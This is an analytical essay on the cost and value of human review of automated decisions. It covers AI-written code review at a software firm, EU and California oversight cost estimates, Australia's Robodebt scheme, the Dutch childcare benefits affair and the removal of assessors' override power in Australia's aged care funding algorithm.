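The cost of producing work with AI can fall much faster than the cost of checking it. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build a theory of the whole economy on this difference. Cheaper computing drives down the cost of automation, while the cost of verification still depends on human time. They predict that firms will increasingly use unchecked output because it is profitable.

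*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the pull requests, or proposed code changes, that each engineer completed. The company reached the goal in April 2026, when active developers averaged 44.3 pull requests, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025. By then, AI had written about 90% of them.

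The company's volume of changes grew 3.1 times, but its pool of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a substantive review, meaning a written comment from a person, fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers filled the gap, and their coverage rose from about 19% to 84%.

Reviewers substantively reviewed about two-thirds more changes than before, because the total number of changes grew 3.1-fold while the share they reviewed substantively fell to 21%. That increase roughly matched the growth in the number of reviewers. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month and handled the extra load by approving about twice as many as before without comment. By these figures, the number of changes that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold. The company got more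 substantive reviews by adding reviewers, but had found no way to get more of them from each reviewer.

In the study by He and colleagues, changes labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to completion than other changes by the same author in the same month, after allowing for size. The AI-labelled changes drew about 9% more comments but went through no more rounds of revision.

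None of this visibly damaged the code. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Much of the lost review could therefore have been unnecessary, though He and colleagues caution that these measures miss many defects and any gradual decline in how easy the code is to maintain. Their evidence comes from one enthusiastic company with unlimited AI budgets, where developers chose when to start using the tools. A company can also reverse a bad code change, but a claimant who is wrongly refused may miss the rent before anyone corrects the decision.

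The evidence from open-source projects is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it.

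### What governments expected oversight to cost

Official estimates of the cost of human oversight are far lower than the benefits office's wage bill. In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission put the cost at €7,764 per AI system, and elsewhere at €5,000 to €8,000 a year, or about a tenth of one full-time job. The deployer would pay this cost. It is not included in the Commission's headline estimate of €100 million to €500 million for all high-risk systems, which covers only the developers' obligations.

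The figures come from the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which the Brussels research institute CEPS and two partners carried out in late 2020. The €7,764 total consists of €6,400 for a tenth of a data scientist's working year, €500 for software, and €864 for 27 hours of administrative work, including training. The researchers acknowledged that oversight was hard to price because they didn't know how many existing systems lacked it, what regulators would accept as meaningful, or whether developers would have to redesign their products.

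The study allowed a tenth of a job for oversight, or 150 hours a year, which is enough to review 750 of the benefits office's 100,000 claims at 12 minutes each. That might pay for someone to monitor the system, but the study's example of the strictest oversight is a rule that only a person may reject an application for social security benefits. Reviewing 20,000 refusals would take about 27 times as much labour as the study allowed. The study also scaled its costs to the price of the software, using a standard unit worth €170,000, and ignored how many decisions the software makes, so a cheap program that decides a million claims would appear to need very little oversight.

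The public argument was mostly about other parts of the estimate. The Center for Data Innovation warned in a study published by the think tank ITIF (2021) that the Act would cost the European economy more than €30 billion by 2025. It applied a 17% compliance cost to all spending on AI. That percentage matches the combined cost of the study's five requirements, about €29,300 per €170,000 unit, of which human oversight makes up roughly a quarter. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) replied that only about 10% of systems would count as high-risk and that many firms already met some of the requirements. It accepted that researchers could reasonably challenge both the 10% share and its cost estimates.

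The critics also counted the cost of a quality management system, which CEPS put at €193,000 to €330,000 for a firm setting one up from scratch. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that Ben Mueller, who wrote the Center's study, defended including this cost. Commission staff called its inclusion misleading because most AI companies already had such a system. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, called for a substitute assessment in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* (2022), partly because he doubted the 10% share. Even if the critics were right on every point, their corrections would not increase the time allowed for reviewing decisions.

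California's estimate has a similar gap. Under the state's final rules, a business need not let people opt out of automated decisions if they can appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the result (Bloomberg Government, *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*). In *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, written for the state's privacy agency, Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024) estimated the cost of an earlier draft. They assumed that each business would need a software developer for four to six hours a day over 60 working days. At $91.14 an hour, that came to between $21,874 and $32,810 per business in the first year, or $835 million across the state. They set later annual costs at 15% to 30% of the first year's. The estimate is the same whether a business hears ten appeals a year or 10,000.

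Business groups thought the agency's estimates were too low. Capitol Matrix Consulting (CMC, 2024) called them "seriously understated", partly because the agency had counted too few businesses. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Proposed Privacy Regulations Will Hurt Business, Consumers* (2024) added that the agency had set pay rates for auditors and employees too low. The agency later narrowed the rules, which cut its ten-year estimate from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025). Both totals include cybersecurity audits and risk assessments, so they don't show the price of human review alone.

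### What the errors avoided are worth

The cost of human review has to be weighed against the harm it prevents, but official assessments rarely put a monetary value on that harm. The California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) could not find reliable data on the benefits to consumers, so it described them in words. It did quantify savings from reduced cybercrime, at an average of almost $19 billion a year over a decade. These savings far exceed the cost of the whole package of regulations, but they come from better security, so they are not evidence that human review pays for itself.

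The benefits office can at least work out what it pays for each error avoided. At €32 an hour, the reference wage in the European study, reviewing every claim costs €640,000 a year. Suppose again that officers catch 60% of the software's errors and wrongly change 1% of its correct decisions:

| Software's error rate | Errors corrected | New errors created | Net errors avoided | Cost per error avoided |
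|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 6,000 | 900 | 5,100 | €125 |
| 5% | 3,000 | 950 | 2,050 | €312 |
| 1% | 600 | 990 | −390 | None avoided |

With these assumptions, reviewing every claim adds more errors than it corrects once the software's error rate falls below about 1.6%. This is a serious argument against universal review of accurate software, and businesses made a similar one to the European Commission, warning that human intervention could make some systems less accurate. But the threshold depends on how well officers review. If they wrongly changed only one correct decision in 1,000, review would still reduce errors when the software's error rate was 1%, at a cost of about €1,280 per error prevented.

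Choosing which claims to review affects the price more than any likely saving on wages would. Suppose 3,000 of the 5,000 errors at a 5% error rate are among the 20,000 refusals. Reviewing only those refusals costs €128,000 and avoids a net 1,630 errors, at about €79 each. Similarly, the best policy Agarwal and colleagues found in their data lets the AI decide cases where its confidence is high and leaves uncertain ones to people, who also see its prediction. Most of the benefit came from dividing the cases this way, and showing people the prediction added almost nothing. Under such a policy, the holiday-pay claim could go unreviewed if the software assigned high confidence to the wrong income figure.

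Paying €312 to avoid an error may still be good value for the public. If the woman with the holiday pay is due €600 a month and waits a month for her appeal, the wrong refusal leaves her €600 short, nearly twice what it would have cost to prevent. The office's accounts record the officers' wages but not her missed rent. If she never appeals, the office keeps the €600, so the error looks like a saving in its accounts.

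## Savings already counted and decisions that must be redone

A government can count the savings from automation in its budget before the software has produced any. Suppose the benefits office's software replaced 20,000 hours of officers' work a year, and the finance ministry cut the office's budget by the €640,000 that those hours cost. The ministry has since promised the money to other programmes. To get its officers back, the office must now ask for €640,000 a year in new spending, although its costs would only return to their old level. The request is even harder to grant if the ministry also counted on paying less in benefits, because wrong refusals help it meet that forecast and correcting them adds to spending.

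An office that admits an error may also have to reopen decisions it thought were finished. If it discovers the holiday-pay mistake after five years, it has 100,000 old refusals and no quick way to tell which ones the mistake affected, because many files lack the payslip. Reviewing them at half an hour each takes 50,000 hours, or 33 staff for a year, and costs €1.6 million in wages. If 5,000 of those claimants are owed €1,800 each, the office must pay another €9 million. A manager who suspects the mistake therefore has a financial reason not to look for it, and that reason gets stronger each year as more refusals accumulate.

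### The check that Robodebt removed

Australia's government faced both problems with Robodebt, a scheme to recover overpaid benefits that began in 2015. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) investigated it after a change of government. According to the commission's overview, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), the Department of Human Services was already comparing the income that benefit recipients declared with what their employers reported to the tax office before the scheme began, but a mismatch only started an inquiry. Each year compliance officers reviewed the 20,000 or so files that seemed most likely to involve a large overpayment. Before the department could raise a debt, they checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't explain the difference, required the employer to supply detailed pay records.

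Robodebt dropped the officer's inquiry and asked recipients to explain the mismatch online. If they didn't reply, or couldn't disprove the employer's figure, the system spread that figure evenly over the period the employer had declared, often the whole year. It then raised a debt for any fortnight in which the average was too high for the benefit paid.

The law based benefits on what people earned each fortnight, so averaging could show income that a person didn't have in that fortnight. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, loses her job, and lives on benefits for the second half. Averaging gives her A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights. The department would conclude that she had concealed A$13,000 during the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing.

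Officials designed the process to involve as few staff as possible. They left the compliance division's telephone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online. Recipients had to account for earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Those who failed to account for their earnings could also face a 10% penalty.

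The legal fault began with officials' choice to use averaging, not with the software. Staff applied averaging by hand from July 2015, while the online system was still being developed. The Attorney-General's Department's summary of the royal commission's report describes pilots with 2,600 recipients earlier that year. About 60% did not respond, far more than the budget had assumed, so officials had reason to expect that averaging would decide most cases.

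Automation greatly increased the number of people exposed to the fault. After the online system's full launch in September 2016, the department sent 20,000 letters a week, equal to the number of files its officers had previously reviewed in a year. By late January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online process. The royal commission concluded that removing the human element was a key factor in the harm.

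### Savings that depended on having no staff

The savings were in the budget before the online system existed. In February 2015 the department put them at A$1.2 billion. The budget that May included a wider package worth A$1.7 billion over five years, most of it from income matching. The plan covered 866,857 mismatches from three financial years. Officers working at the old pace would have needed 43 years to review them. A separate department, the Department of Social Services, was responsible for benefits policy and law. One of its officials, Andrew Whitecross, told the royal commission that "the number itself was a goal of the process", according to Canberra Daily's *Key robodebt figures front royal commission*.

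In January 2017, amid widespread press coverage of false debts, the office of the human services minister, Alan Tudge, asked what would happen if staff calculated the debts instead of the automated system. The department replied that manual processing would save A$150 million and automation A$1.2 billion, according to The Canberra Times' *Ex minister denies indifference to robodebt legality*. Returning the calculation to staff would therefore have cut the expected savings by A$1.05 billion.

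Most of those savings were never made. Across the scheme's several versions, the government budgeted for savings of A$4.772 billion between 2014–15 and 2021–22. The royal commission estimated that it saved A$406 million, less than a tenth of that amount, and spent A$971 million on running the scheme and winding it back. The net cost was A$565 million, which the government accepted as accurate. The department had overestimated the number of debts and their average size. It also had to hire many temporary workers to answer enquiries after the online process failed, and from 2018 it used labour-hire companies because ministers didn't want more permanent public servants.

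Tudge's changes in 2017 brought people back into part of the process by adding a manual step before the department calculated a debt by averaging. The department kept using this method, although the law did not support it. Over the following three financial years, between 52% and 66% of the debts still relied on averaging.

The royal commission recommended that departments document the assumptions behind savings from compliance measures and give them to the finance department for testing. It also wanted budget proposals to state whether they needed a change in the law, and to include any legal advice on this. These rules could have exposed Robodebt's central defect in 2015. But they would still let a government count well-documented savings in advance, so restoring staff could still appear as new spending.

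### Warnings and the scheme's defence

The government had legal warnings before it approved the scheme. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that debts based on averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. Human Services found the same year that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts calculated by hand. In January 2015, Whitecross strongly advised against the proposal. Human Services officials then removed references to averaging from the draft, and the version that went to Cabinet included an assurance that the department would not change how it assessed income.

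Staff who handled the cases objected too. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned her superiors in 2016 that the process could not gather the information needed to calculate a debt properly. In January 2017 she wrote to the department's head, Kathryn Campbell. The royal commission found that Campbell failed to engage with Taylor's concerns.

The best argument for the scheme was that the department had used averaging for years and that recipients could correct the figure before owing anything. Tudge told the royal commission that he had acted as "an implementer of the policy" rather than as a lawyer, and trusted that the Cabinet process had dealt with whether the scheme was legal. Scott Morrison, who was social services minister when Cabinet approved the scheme, argued that protecting the benefits system unavoidably places obligations on recipients, as The New Daily's *Department bosses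 to face robodebt inquiry* (2022) reports.

Part of this defence was true. Officers had used averaging before Robodebt, and the royal commission considered it legitimate where other evidence showed that someone's income was steady. Robodebt used it without that evidence. Morrison testified that officials had told him this use was an established practice, but the commission rejected his testimony as untrue. Someone who had moved house and never received the letter also had little chance to correct the figure.

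Ministers publicly defended the scheme as a way to recover taxpayers' money, and the government's media campaign singled out individual recipients who had complained. The department had reported that about 80% of its letters ended in a debt. It denied that this meant a 20% error rate, maintaining that the other recipients had explained the mismatch. But many of the debts were based on averaging, so the 80% figure couldn't show that they were correct.

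The defenders' most useful document was the Commonwealth Ombudsman's April 2017 report, which concluded that the system's rules accurately reflected the legislation. The Department of Social Services had first withheld its 2014 legal advice from the Ombudsman, then supplied it while falsely claiming that Human Services had since changed the process to address the legal concerns. For the next two years, ministers and officials cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

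Appeals corrected individual debts but did not stop the scheme. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed benefit decisions, repeatedly ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department recalculated the debts in those cases, did not appeal, and kept averaging for everyone else. Because the tribunal didn't publish decisions at this level, other recipients had little chance of learning about them. A law firm reached the same conclusion in draft advice in August 2018, but officials neither had it finalised nor acted on it.

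### Court cases, refunds and settlements

Two recipients forced the government to act in 2019 by challenging their debts in the Federal Court. After Madeleine Masterton sued, the department recalculated her debt as zero, which avoided a ruling on averaging. It also sought advice from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who concluded in September that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence of steady income. The government then settled the second case, brought by Deanna Amato, and the court declared that the averaged data could not support her debt.

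On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely on that basis. Stuart Robert, then the minister, told the royal commission that he had been a "dutiful cabinet minister" who defended the policy in public while moving quickly to end it, Riotact reports. The commission accepted that he had to support Cabinet's decisions, but not that this required him to cite accuracy figures he knew could not be right.

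The government closed the scheme completely in June 2020, after the Solicitor-General had advised that the government was bound to lose part of a class action brought by recipients. It promised to refund what people had repaid on any debt based wholly or partly on averaging, and to cancel what they still owed. It refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion.

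By cancelling the debts as a group, the government avoided reviewing them one by one. At the old rate of 20,000 a year, officers would have needed 19 years to reopen one file for each of those 381,000 people. But the government also gave up money from people who really had been overpaid. It could cancel the debts this way partly because it knew what each person had paid and could return it.

The government agreed to pay compensation as well as refunds. It agreed to settle the class action in November 2020, and Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* records that group members received about A$112 million in 2022. Their lawyers appealed in September 2024, after the royal commission uncovered new evidence. A year later the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to Federal Court approval (InDaily's *Govt agrees to further $475m robodebt settlement* (2025)).

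The further agreement also allowed up to A$60 million for administering the payments and A$13.5 million for legal costs, according to the Attorney-General's Department, bringing its maximum value to A$548.5 million. Late registration closed on 15 May 2026, almost 11 years after staff began averaging incomes by hand. The refunds, the 2022 payments and the new compensation total about A$1.33 billion. Chronicle.lu's *Australia agrees to record 309m payout to victims of illegal debt recovery* gives a total of A$2.4 billion. Totals vary with how much of the cancelled debt they include, and some of that debt may overlap with the refunds.

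### Why officials resisted

The budget motive is well documented, both in the two savings estimates of January 2017 and in the evidence of Karen Harfield, who had managed customer compliance at Human Services. The New Daily reports her saying that some senior staff resisted an overhaul because the budget targets required more interventions. Tudge, however, said he could not recall his state of mind about the savings.

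Written evidence also shows that at least one department lawyer understood the legal risk. In 2018 the lawyer noted that appealing one tribunal decision would bring the question of illegality into the open and undermine the department's "whole approach". The Department of Social Services discontinued the appeal, but the note doesn't prove that everyone involved in dropping the appeal was trying to avoid that risk.

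The evidence that officials wanted to avoid blame is mostly inference. Human Services had hired the consultancy PwC to review the scheme, but never took delivery of the nearly finished report. The royal commission inferred that Campbell had stopped the report to protect the department's reputation and her own. It also concluded that Tudge's improvements in 2017 were partly meant to save face, but accepted that he wanted the system to work better and believed Cabinet's decision bound him. Frimpong argues that a failed system's effects may persist partly because people keep relying on its reasoning to obscure their own responsibility. This general explanation can't establish what a particular official intended.

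The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people referred by the royal commission and supported only some of the royal commission's accusations. It found that Mark Withnell, a Human Services manager, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they prepared the 2015 Cabinet submission, and that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It classed both as serious corrupt conduct, but did not refer either person to prosecutors because it lacked enough admissible evidence. It found that the other four, including Morrison and Campbell, had not engaged in corrupt conduct. That finding applies a legal test to specific events, so it does not vindicate the scheme or settle every question about their motives.

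### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Refunding a known sum is simpler than repairing the damage caused by a wrongful demand. From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning algorithm to select childcare benefit applications that might be fraudulent. Frimpong recounts that the algorithm treated dual nationality as a risk factor and disproportionately selected families with a migration background. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2020 that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud and often made them repay tens of thousands of euros.

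The algorithm helped decide whom the authority investigated, but it does not explain the size of the demands. The demands were so large because officials read the law harshly, so that a small error could cost a family its whole allowance for the year. Dutch courts upheld that practice for years. The inquiry found that the authority's conduct had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. If the authority had switched off the algorithm but kept the practice, caseworkers might have investigated different families, but they would still have ruined some of them.

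Compensation had to account for losses that did not appear in payment records. Some families had gone into debt or bankruptcy, and youth-protection services had removed children from their homes in more than 1,600 instances. Two families who had repaid the same amount could therefore need very different compensation. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021, but government reports that year showed that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received redress.

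If a caseworker needed 40 hours to read one family's file, hear its account and assess its losses, even the original 26,000 families would occupy about 690 caseworkers for a year. This is an illustration, not a Dutch staffing figure, and it leaves out the claims an authority would have to examine before rejecting them. A flat payment to everyone would reduce that work, but it would give too little to the worst affected and might go to people the authority had treated correctly.

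### Stopping jobseeker penalties

Australia responded earlier to doubts about another automated system, the Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalises jobseekers who fail to meet the conditions of their benefits, such as looking for work. By the time the Ombudsman reported on the framework's automatic cancellations in August 2025, the employment department (DEWR) had already paused all reductions and cancellations for such failures. The department's head explained in the *Secretary’s statement in response to the Ombudsman’s report* (2025) that she had acted over the previous year because of concerns that the system was not operating in line with the law.

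She also refused to resume the penalties until the department could clearly show that the process was lawful. Under Robodebt, by contrast, the department resumed averaging after a partial suspension in 2017 and left recipients and their lawyers to prove it unlawful. For the jobseeker framework, the department commissioned a legal review of the decisions and a separate check of the software against its policy and business rules. The Ombudsman published a second report in December 2025, and the department accepted the recommendations that concerned it (DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025)). Services Australia, which pays the benefits, was partly responsible for other recommendations.

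A pause prevents new mistakes, but someone still has to examine the cancellations that took effect before it. Pausing penalties is also much easier than pausing decisions to grant benefits. While penalties are on hold, jobseekers keep their payments and the government needs no extra staff to decide their cases. If the benefits office stopped deciding claims, no new claimant would receive anything, including the woman with the holiday pay. The office could switch off its software only if it had officers ready to take over or was willing to pay people before checking their claims.

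## The fight over Australia's aged care algorithm

Australia's aged care system still has trained assessors who visit older people and ask how they manage at home. Since 1 November 2025, software has turned the answers into a level of government-funded help, and assessors can't change that level even when they think it is wrong. Opposition parties, advocates for older people and the Commonwealth Ombudsman want to restore assessors' power to override the software. The government voted against a bill to do so and has offered narrower remedies.

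The program, Support at Home, subsidises services such as cleaning, meal preparation and gardening so that people can keep living at home. On 30 June 2026, more than 390,000 people had ongoing packages, and over 106,000 were waiting for the level of help the government had approved for them, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. The software affects how much help people get and how long they wait for it.

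### From an interview to a funding level

Suppose an assessor visits an 84-year-old widower with Parkinson's disease, whose daughter helps him wash and dress. The assessor enters his answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a digital questionnaire, and can add whichever of 11 clinically validated tests his condition calls for. An algorithm then works out his funding level in three layers, according to internal documents that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law.

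The first layer covers what he can do for himself. The second covers how well his needs are already met, for instance by his daughter. The third adjusts for "compounding factors", which make his case more complex than that of someone with the same abilities and help. The Aged Care Rules 2025, which have legal force, spell out the first two layers but not the regression equations (formulas that analysts fit to past data) that make up the third.

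The result is one of eight levels of ongoing support, a place in the Commonwealth Home Support Programme, a separate entry-level scheme, or no ongoing support at home. If he qualifies for Support at Home, a second algorithm assigns him a priority category, which affects how soon his funding arrives.

Another official, the assessment delegate, then makes the legal decision from the assessor's record. The delegate must follow the criteria in the Rules, which the department reads as leaving no room for a different level of ongoing support. So the widower waits for a decision from someone who is, in Baum and Laux's terms, in the loop but has no influence over the level, the most important part of the decision. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* argues that the popular comparison with Robodebt doesn't quite work, because an assessor still sits down with each person.

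The assessor still judges how to score the widower's difficulties, decides which tests to use and works out a support plan with him. The assessor may also override the software to recommend residential care or certain short-term services, such as restorative or end-of-life care, but may not move him from level 3 to level 4. The department makes no exception for First Nations people in its guidance, although it asks assessors to consider culturally appropriate tests.

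The override function also remains in the software. Users must enter a reason for each override, and the department planned to monitor overrides and raise improper ones with assessment organisations as part of managing their contracts. Those contracts are worth A$1.5 billion over five years, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System*, so the organisations have good reason to comply.

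A decision can be changed in two ways. If someone finds an error in the assessment, a delegate can request a correction within 42 days of the decision. The widower or his registered supporter can also write to the department within 28 days of receiving the notice to ask it to reconsider. Both routes help if the assessor recorded an answer wrongly. If every answer is accurate and the level still seems too low, a reviewer who must apply the same Rules appears to have little room to raise it.

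### How the override disappeared

The algorithm originated in a three-month trial that began in April 2023 and collected 22,002 assessments. The department wanted to use the data to build a new system for classifying people's needs and to estimate the cost of the reforms. It hired Taylor Fry, an analytics consultancy, to judge whether the data were good enough.

Taylor Fry's review was much narrower than the department's later use of the trial might suggest. The consultants examined the data but not the model the department was building from them. They mainly considered whether the data suited a classification system that would run alongside human funding decisions in 2024–25. They thought it prudent to run any such system for a period without letting it determine funding. They wrote that whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker was "out of scope".

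The trial also provided less evidence on particular conditions than the number of assessments suggests. Assessors used some tests only when a person met certain criteria, and the scales for urinary incontinence, faecal incontinence and depression were each included in fewer than 3% of assessments, or under 660 cases. Assessors rarely used the cognition tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them to. Taylor Fry expected the data to be a rich source if the department could develop a robust model, but urged it to validate the data further before relying on the review.

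The consultants understood that substantial testing would follow, and that the results would help determine whether a person kept final responsibility for funding. Senators later learned at a hearing that the government had decided in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget to remove the override, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. The Parliament of Australia's *Public Hearings* dates the hearing to 1 April 2026. The budget came out in May 2024, about 18 months before Support at Home began. The released documents are heavily redacted and don't show which test results the government had when it decided.

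The organisations that employ assessors received the final instructions on the eve of the launch. On 14 October 2025 officials were still finalising dot points on the override. The department scheduled the new edition of its assessment manual for 31 October and prepared talking points for phone calls to the organisations that day. The talking points presented the change as a clarification, but also said that the circumstances permitting an override were "now limited". One question on a list of likely questions was blunter, beginning "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement".

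In its answer, the department cited the 22,000 assessments and the assessors' role in entering good information. It also told staff that it would watch the results and update the algorithm. By then, changes to the algorithm had also drawn on more than 200,000 assessments completed in 2024–25. But the Ombudsman later found that the trials and consultations the department cited concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

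### The argument for consistency

The department removed the override because it believed people with similar needs had been getting different amounts of funding. Some had received more than they needed, and about A$4 billion in home care funding lay unspent while others waited. The department described a standard method as a consistent and fair way to divide limited money. On this view, the widower's level should depend on his needs, not on whether his assessor is generous, strict or easily persuaded by his family.

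This is a stronger argument than saving money. When there is a queue, an assessor who moves one person up a level uses money that could have paid for someone else's care, and nobody at the assessment represents that other person. Allowing overrides also gives families a reason to press the assessor, and those who know the system best are likely to press hardest. Ruling out overrides protects people who don't know they could argue.

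However, the algorithm makes results consistent only after the assessor has entered the answers. Two assessors may disagree about whether the widower needs some help with washing or a lot, and the software will then give him different levels. The rule stops assessors from departing from the result, but it doesn't stop their answers from differing, and it may even make them differ more. An assessor who believes he needs level 4 and has no honest way to give it to him may be tempted to exaggerate his difficulties, whereas a recorded override would at least reveal the disagreement.

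An algorithm can also be consistently wrong. Suppose 1,000 people have the same condition and all need level 5. Assessors using their own judgment might give level 5 to 700 of them, level 4 to 150 and level 6 to the other 150. An algorithm that undervalues the condition might give all 1,000 level 4. It would be wrong every time, while the assessors would be right 70% of the time. An algorithm that gave everyone level 5 would be just as consistent, and the department's case for it would be excellent. The department therefore needs evidence that the levels match people's needs, as well as evidence of consistency.

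Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* points out that no studies show how well the integrated assessments predict the services people use or what happens to them. It adds that the algorithm may give systematically less funding than experts would, and warns that the errors of the 11 tests compound when the algorithm combines them. If each test had a 5% chance of a misleading score, and the errors were independent, someone who took three tests would have a 14% chance of at least one misleading score. For the few people who take all 11, the chance would be 43%. One misleading score might not change the person's funding level.

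The A$4 billion is hard to interpret too. It may mean that people had more funding than they needed, but people can also leave money unspent because no provider has staff available, or because they are saving it for when their health gets worse. Money still went unspent after the override was removed. HeadTopics reports that Rebekha Sharkie, a crossbench MP, told Parliament that the government had underspent by A$1.4 billion in the last financial year. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, blamed providers' limited capacity, while Sharkie cited industry figures suggesting that providers could have served another 30,000 people. The two sums may not be comparable, and neither by itself shows that assessors were too generous.

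### Complaints after the launch

Complaints rose after the launch, especially about being unable to change the algorithm's decision once an assessment was over, according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. Complaints are a poor guide to how often the algorithm is wrong, because some people object to a correct decision, and others are too ill to complain or don't know what level they should have received.

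Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* reports that Ageing Australia, which represents providers, gave the government more than 150 examples of results it considered incorrect, and that the Older Persons Advocacy Network described hundreds of complaints. Providers have a financial interest in higher funding, though that doesn't make their examples wrong. The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* reports that some people were assessed as needing less support than they already had. This might be a correction if, as the department's theory holds, some people had too much support, but a lower result is harder to explain for someone whose condition is getting worse.

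SocialMag describes one such complaint to the Ombudsman. A family's mother had a progressive neurological disease and substantial needs, but the system made her wait 10 to 11 months. The priority algorithm matters most in cases like hers, because a person whose illness advances quickly may need a different level of help by the time the first one arrives.

The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) listed long waits, co-payments, rising prices and flaws in the IAT among the features of the program that were too often accelerating people's decline. An override could raise the widower's level, but it wouldn't make a provider available or help him pay his share of the bill. HeadTopics reports that more than 6,400 people died while waiting for their funding. That figure shows how old and ill the applicants are, but not how many deaths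 a faster or more accurate decision would have prevented.

When a result was wrong, the department tended to attribute it to the information the assessor had entered. Monique Ryan, an independent MP, replied that this "missed the point", according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. The department's explanation must be right in some cases, since the software depends entirely on the assessor's answers. But a result can also be wrong when the answers are accurate, if the formula gives too little weight to what makes the person's life difficult. Ruling out that kind of error would require testing the formula itself.

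### The bill and the government's concessions

Pressure for an outside investigation grew in the Australian autumn of 2026, and the Ombudsman announced an inquiry in April. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) called for human oversight and a review process that was easy for older people to use. Critics already saw a limit to the inquiry, since the Ombudsman examines how government makes and explains decisions. HelloCare (2026) compared investigating complaints without examining the algorithm to auditing wrong answers without checking the formula behind them.

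In June the government was carrying out a "rapid review" of how the system set priorities, but The Weekly SOURCE (2026) confirmed that the review did not cover human oversight. Anne Ruston, the opposition's health and aged care spokeswoman, then brought forward a bill to restore assessors' power to override the system. HelloCare's *Coalition vows to give aged care assessors the power to overrule* (2026) called it one of the more consequential reversals of the government's aged care reforms.

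The bill would let a qualified assessor overturn the result if they found that the IAT had underestimated a person's needs or priority. It would also require more transparent decision notices and let anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 get a reassessment with backdated effect. The override would allow an assessor to raise the widower's level but not lower it. That would protect him from a mistaken cut, but it wouldn't address the department's complaint that some people received too much.

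Shortly before the vote, the government announced that it would allow human intervention in "outlier" cases. The Senate passed the bill anyway on 2 July 2026, according to the Australian Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026). The Greens had sponsored it with the Coalition, the main conservative opposition, and the independent senator David Pocock. One Nation, a right-wing populist party, also supported it, and the governing Labor party voted against it, according to the opposition MP Andrew Wallace's *Coalition wins Senate backing to restore human judgement to aged care assessments*. The bill has support from parties that agree on little else, but it must also pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority.

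Ageing Australia and the Older Persons Advocacy Network welcomed the concession but wanted it to go further. Sector leaders argued that professional judgement should be available in every assessment, since nobody can say in advance which cases are outliers. The network's chief executive, Craig Gear, also asked how appeals would work and how the process would handle changes in a person's circumstances.

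By then the government had also created an exception for people with motor neurone disease, a fatal illness that progressively weakens the muscles, and a temporary workaround that involved a double assessment. Ruston argued that these measures were an admission of failure: "Either the IAT works, or it doesn't." That is too simple, because a formula can suit most people and fail a few with unusual illnesses. But the exception does weaken the argument that uniform rules are fair to everyone, because it helps people whose disease has attracted political attention and leaves others, such as the widower with Parkinson's disease, hoping that someone will notice theirs.

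The department also introduced a function for editing completed assessments. An expert told The Medical Republic that it created inefficiencies and avoided the deeper questions about the tool. Editing an answer makes sense if the assessor left out a recent fall. But if the answers are right and only the level is wrong, staff would have to alter accurate information to get a better result, and the department would later use the altered answers to judge how well its algorithm worked.

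### What the Ombudsman and the Senate committee found

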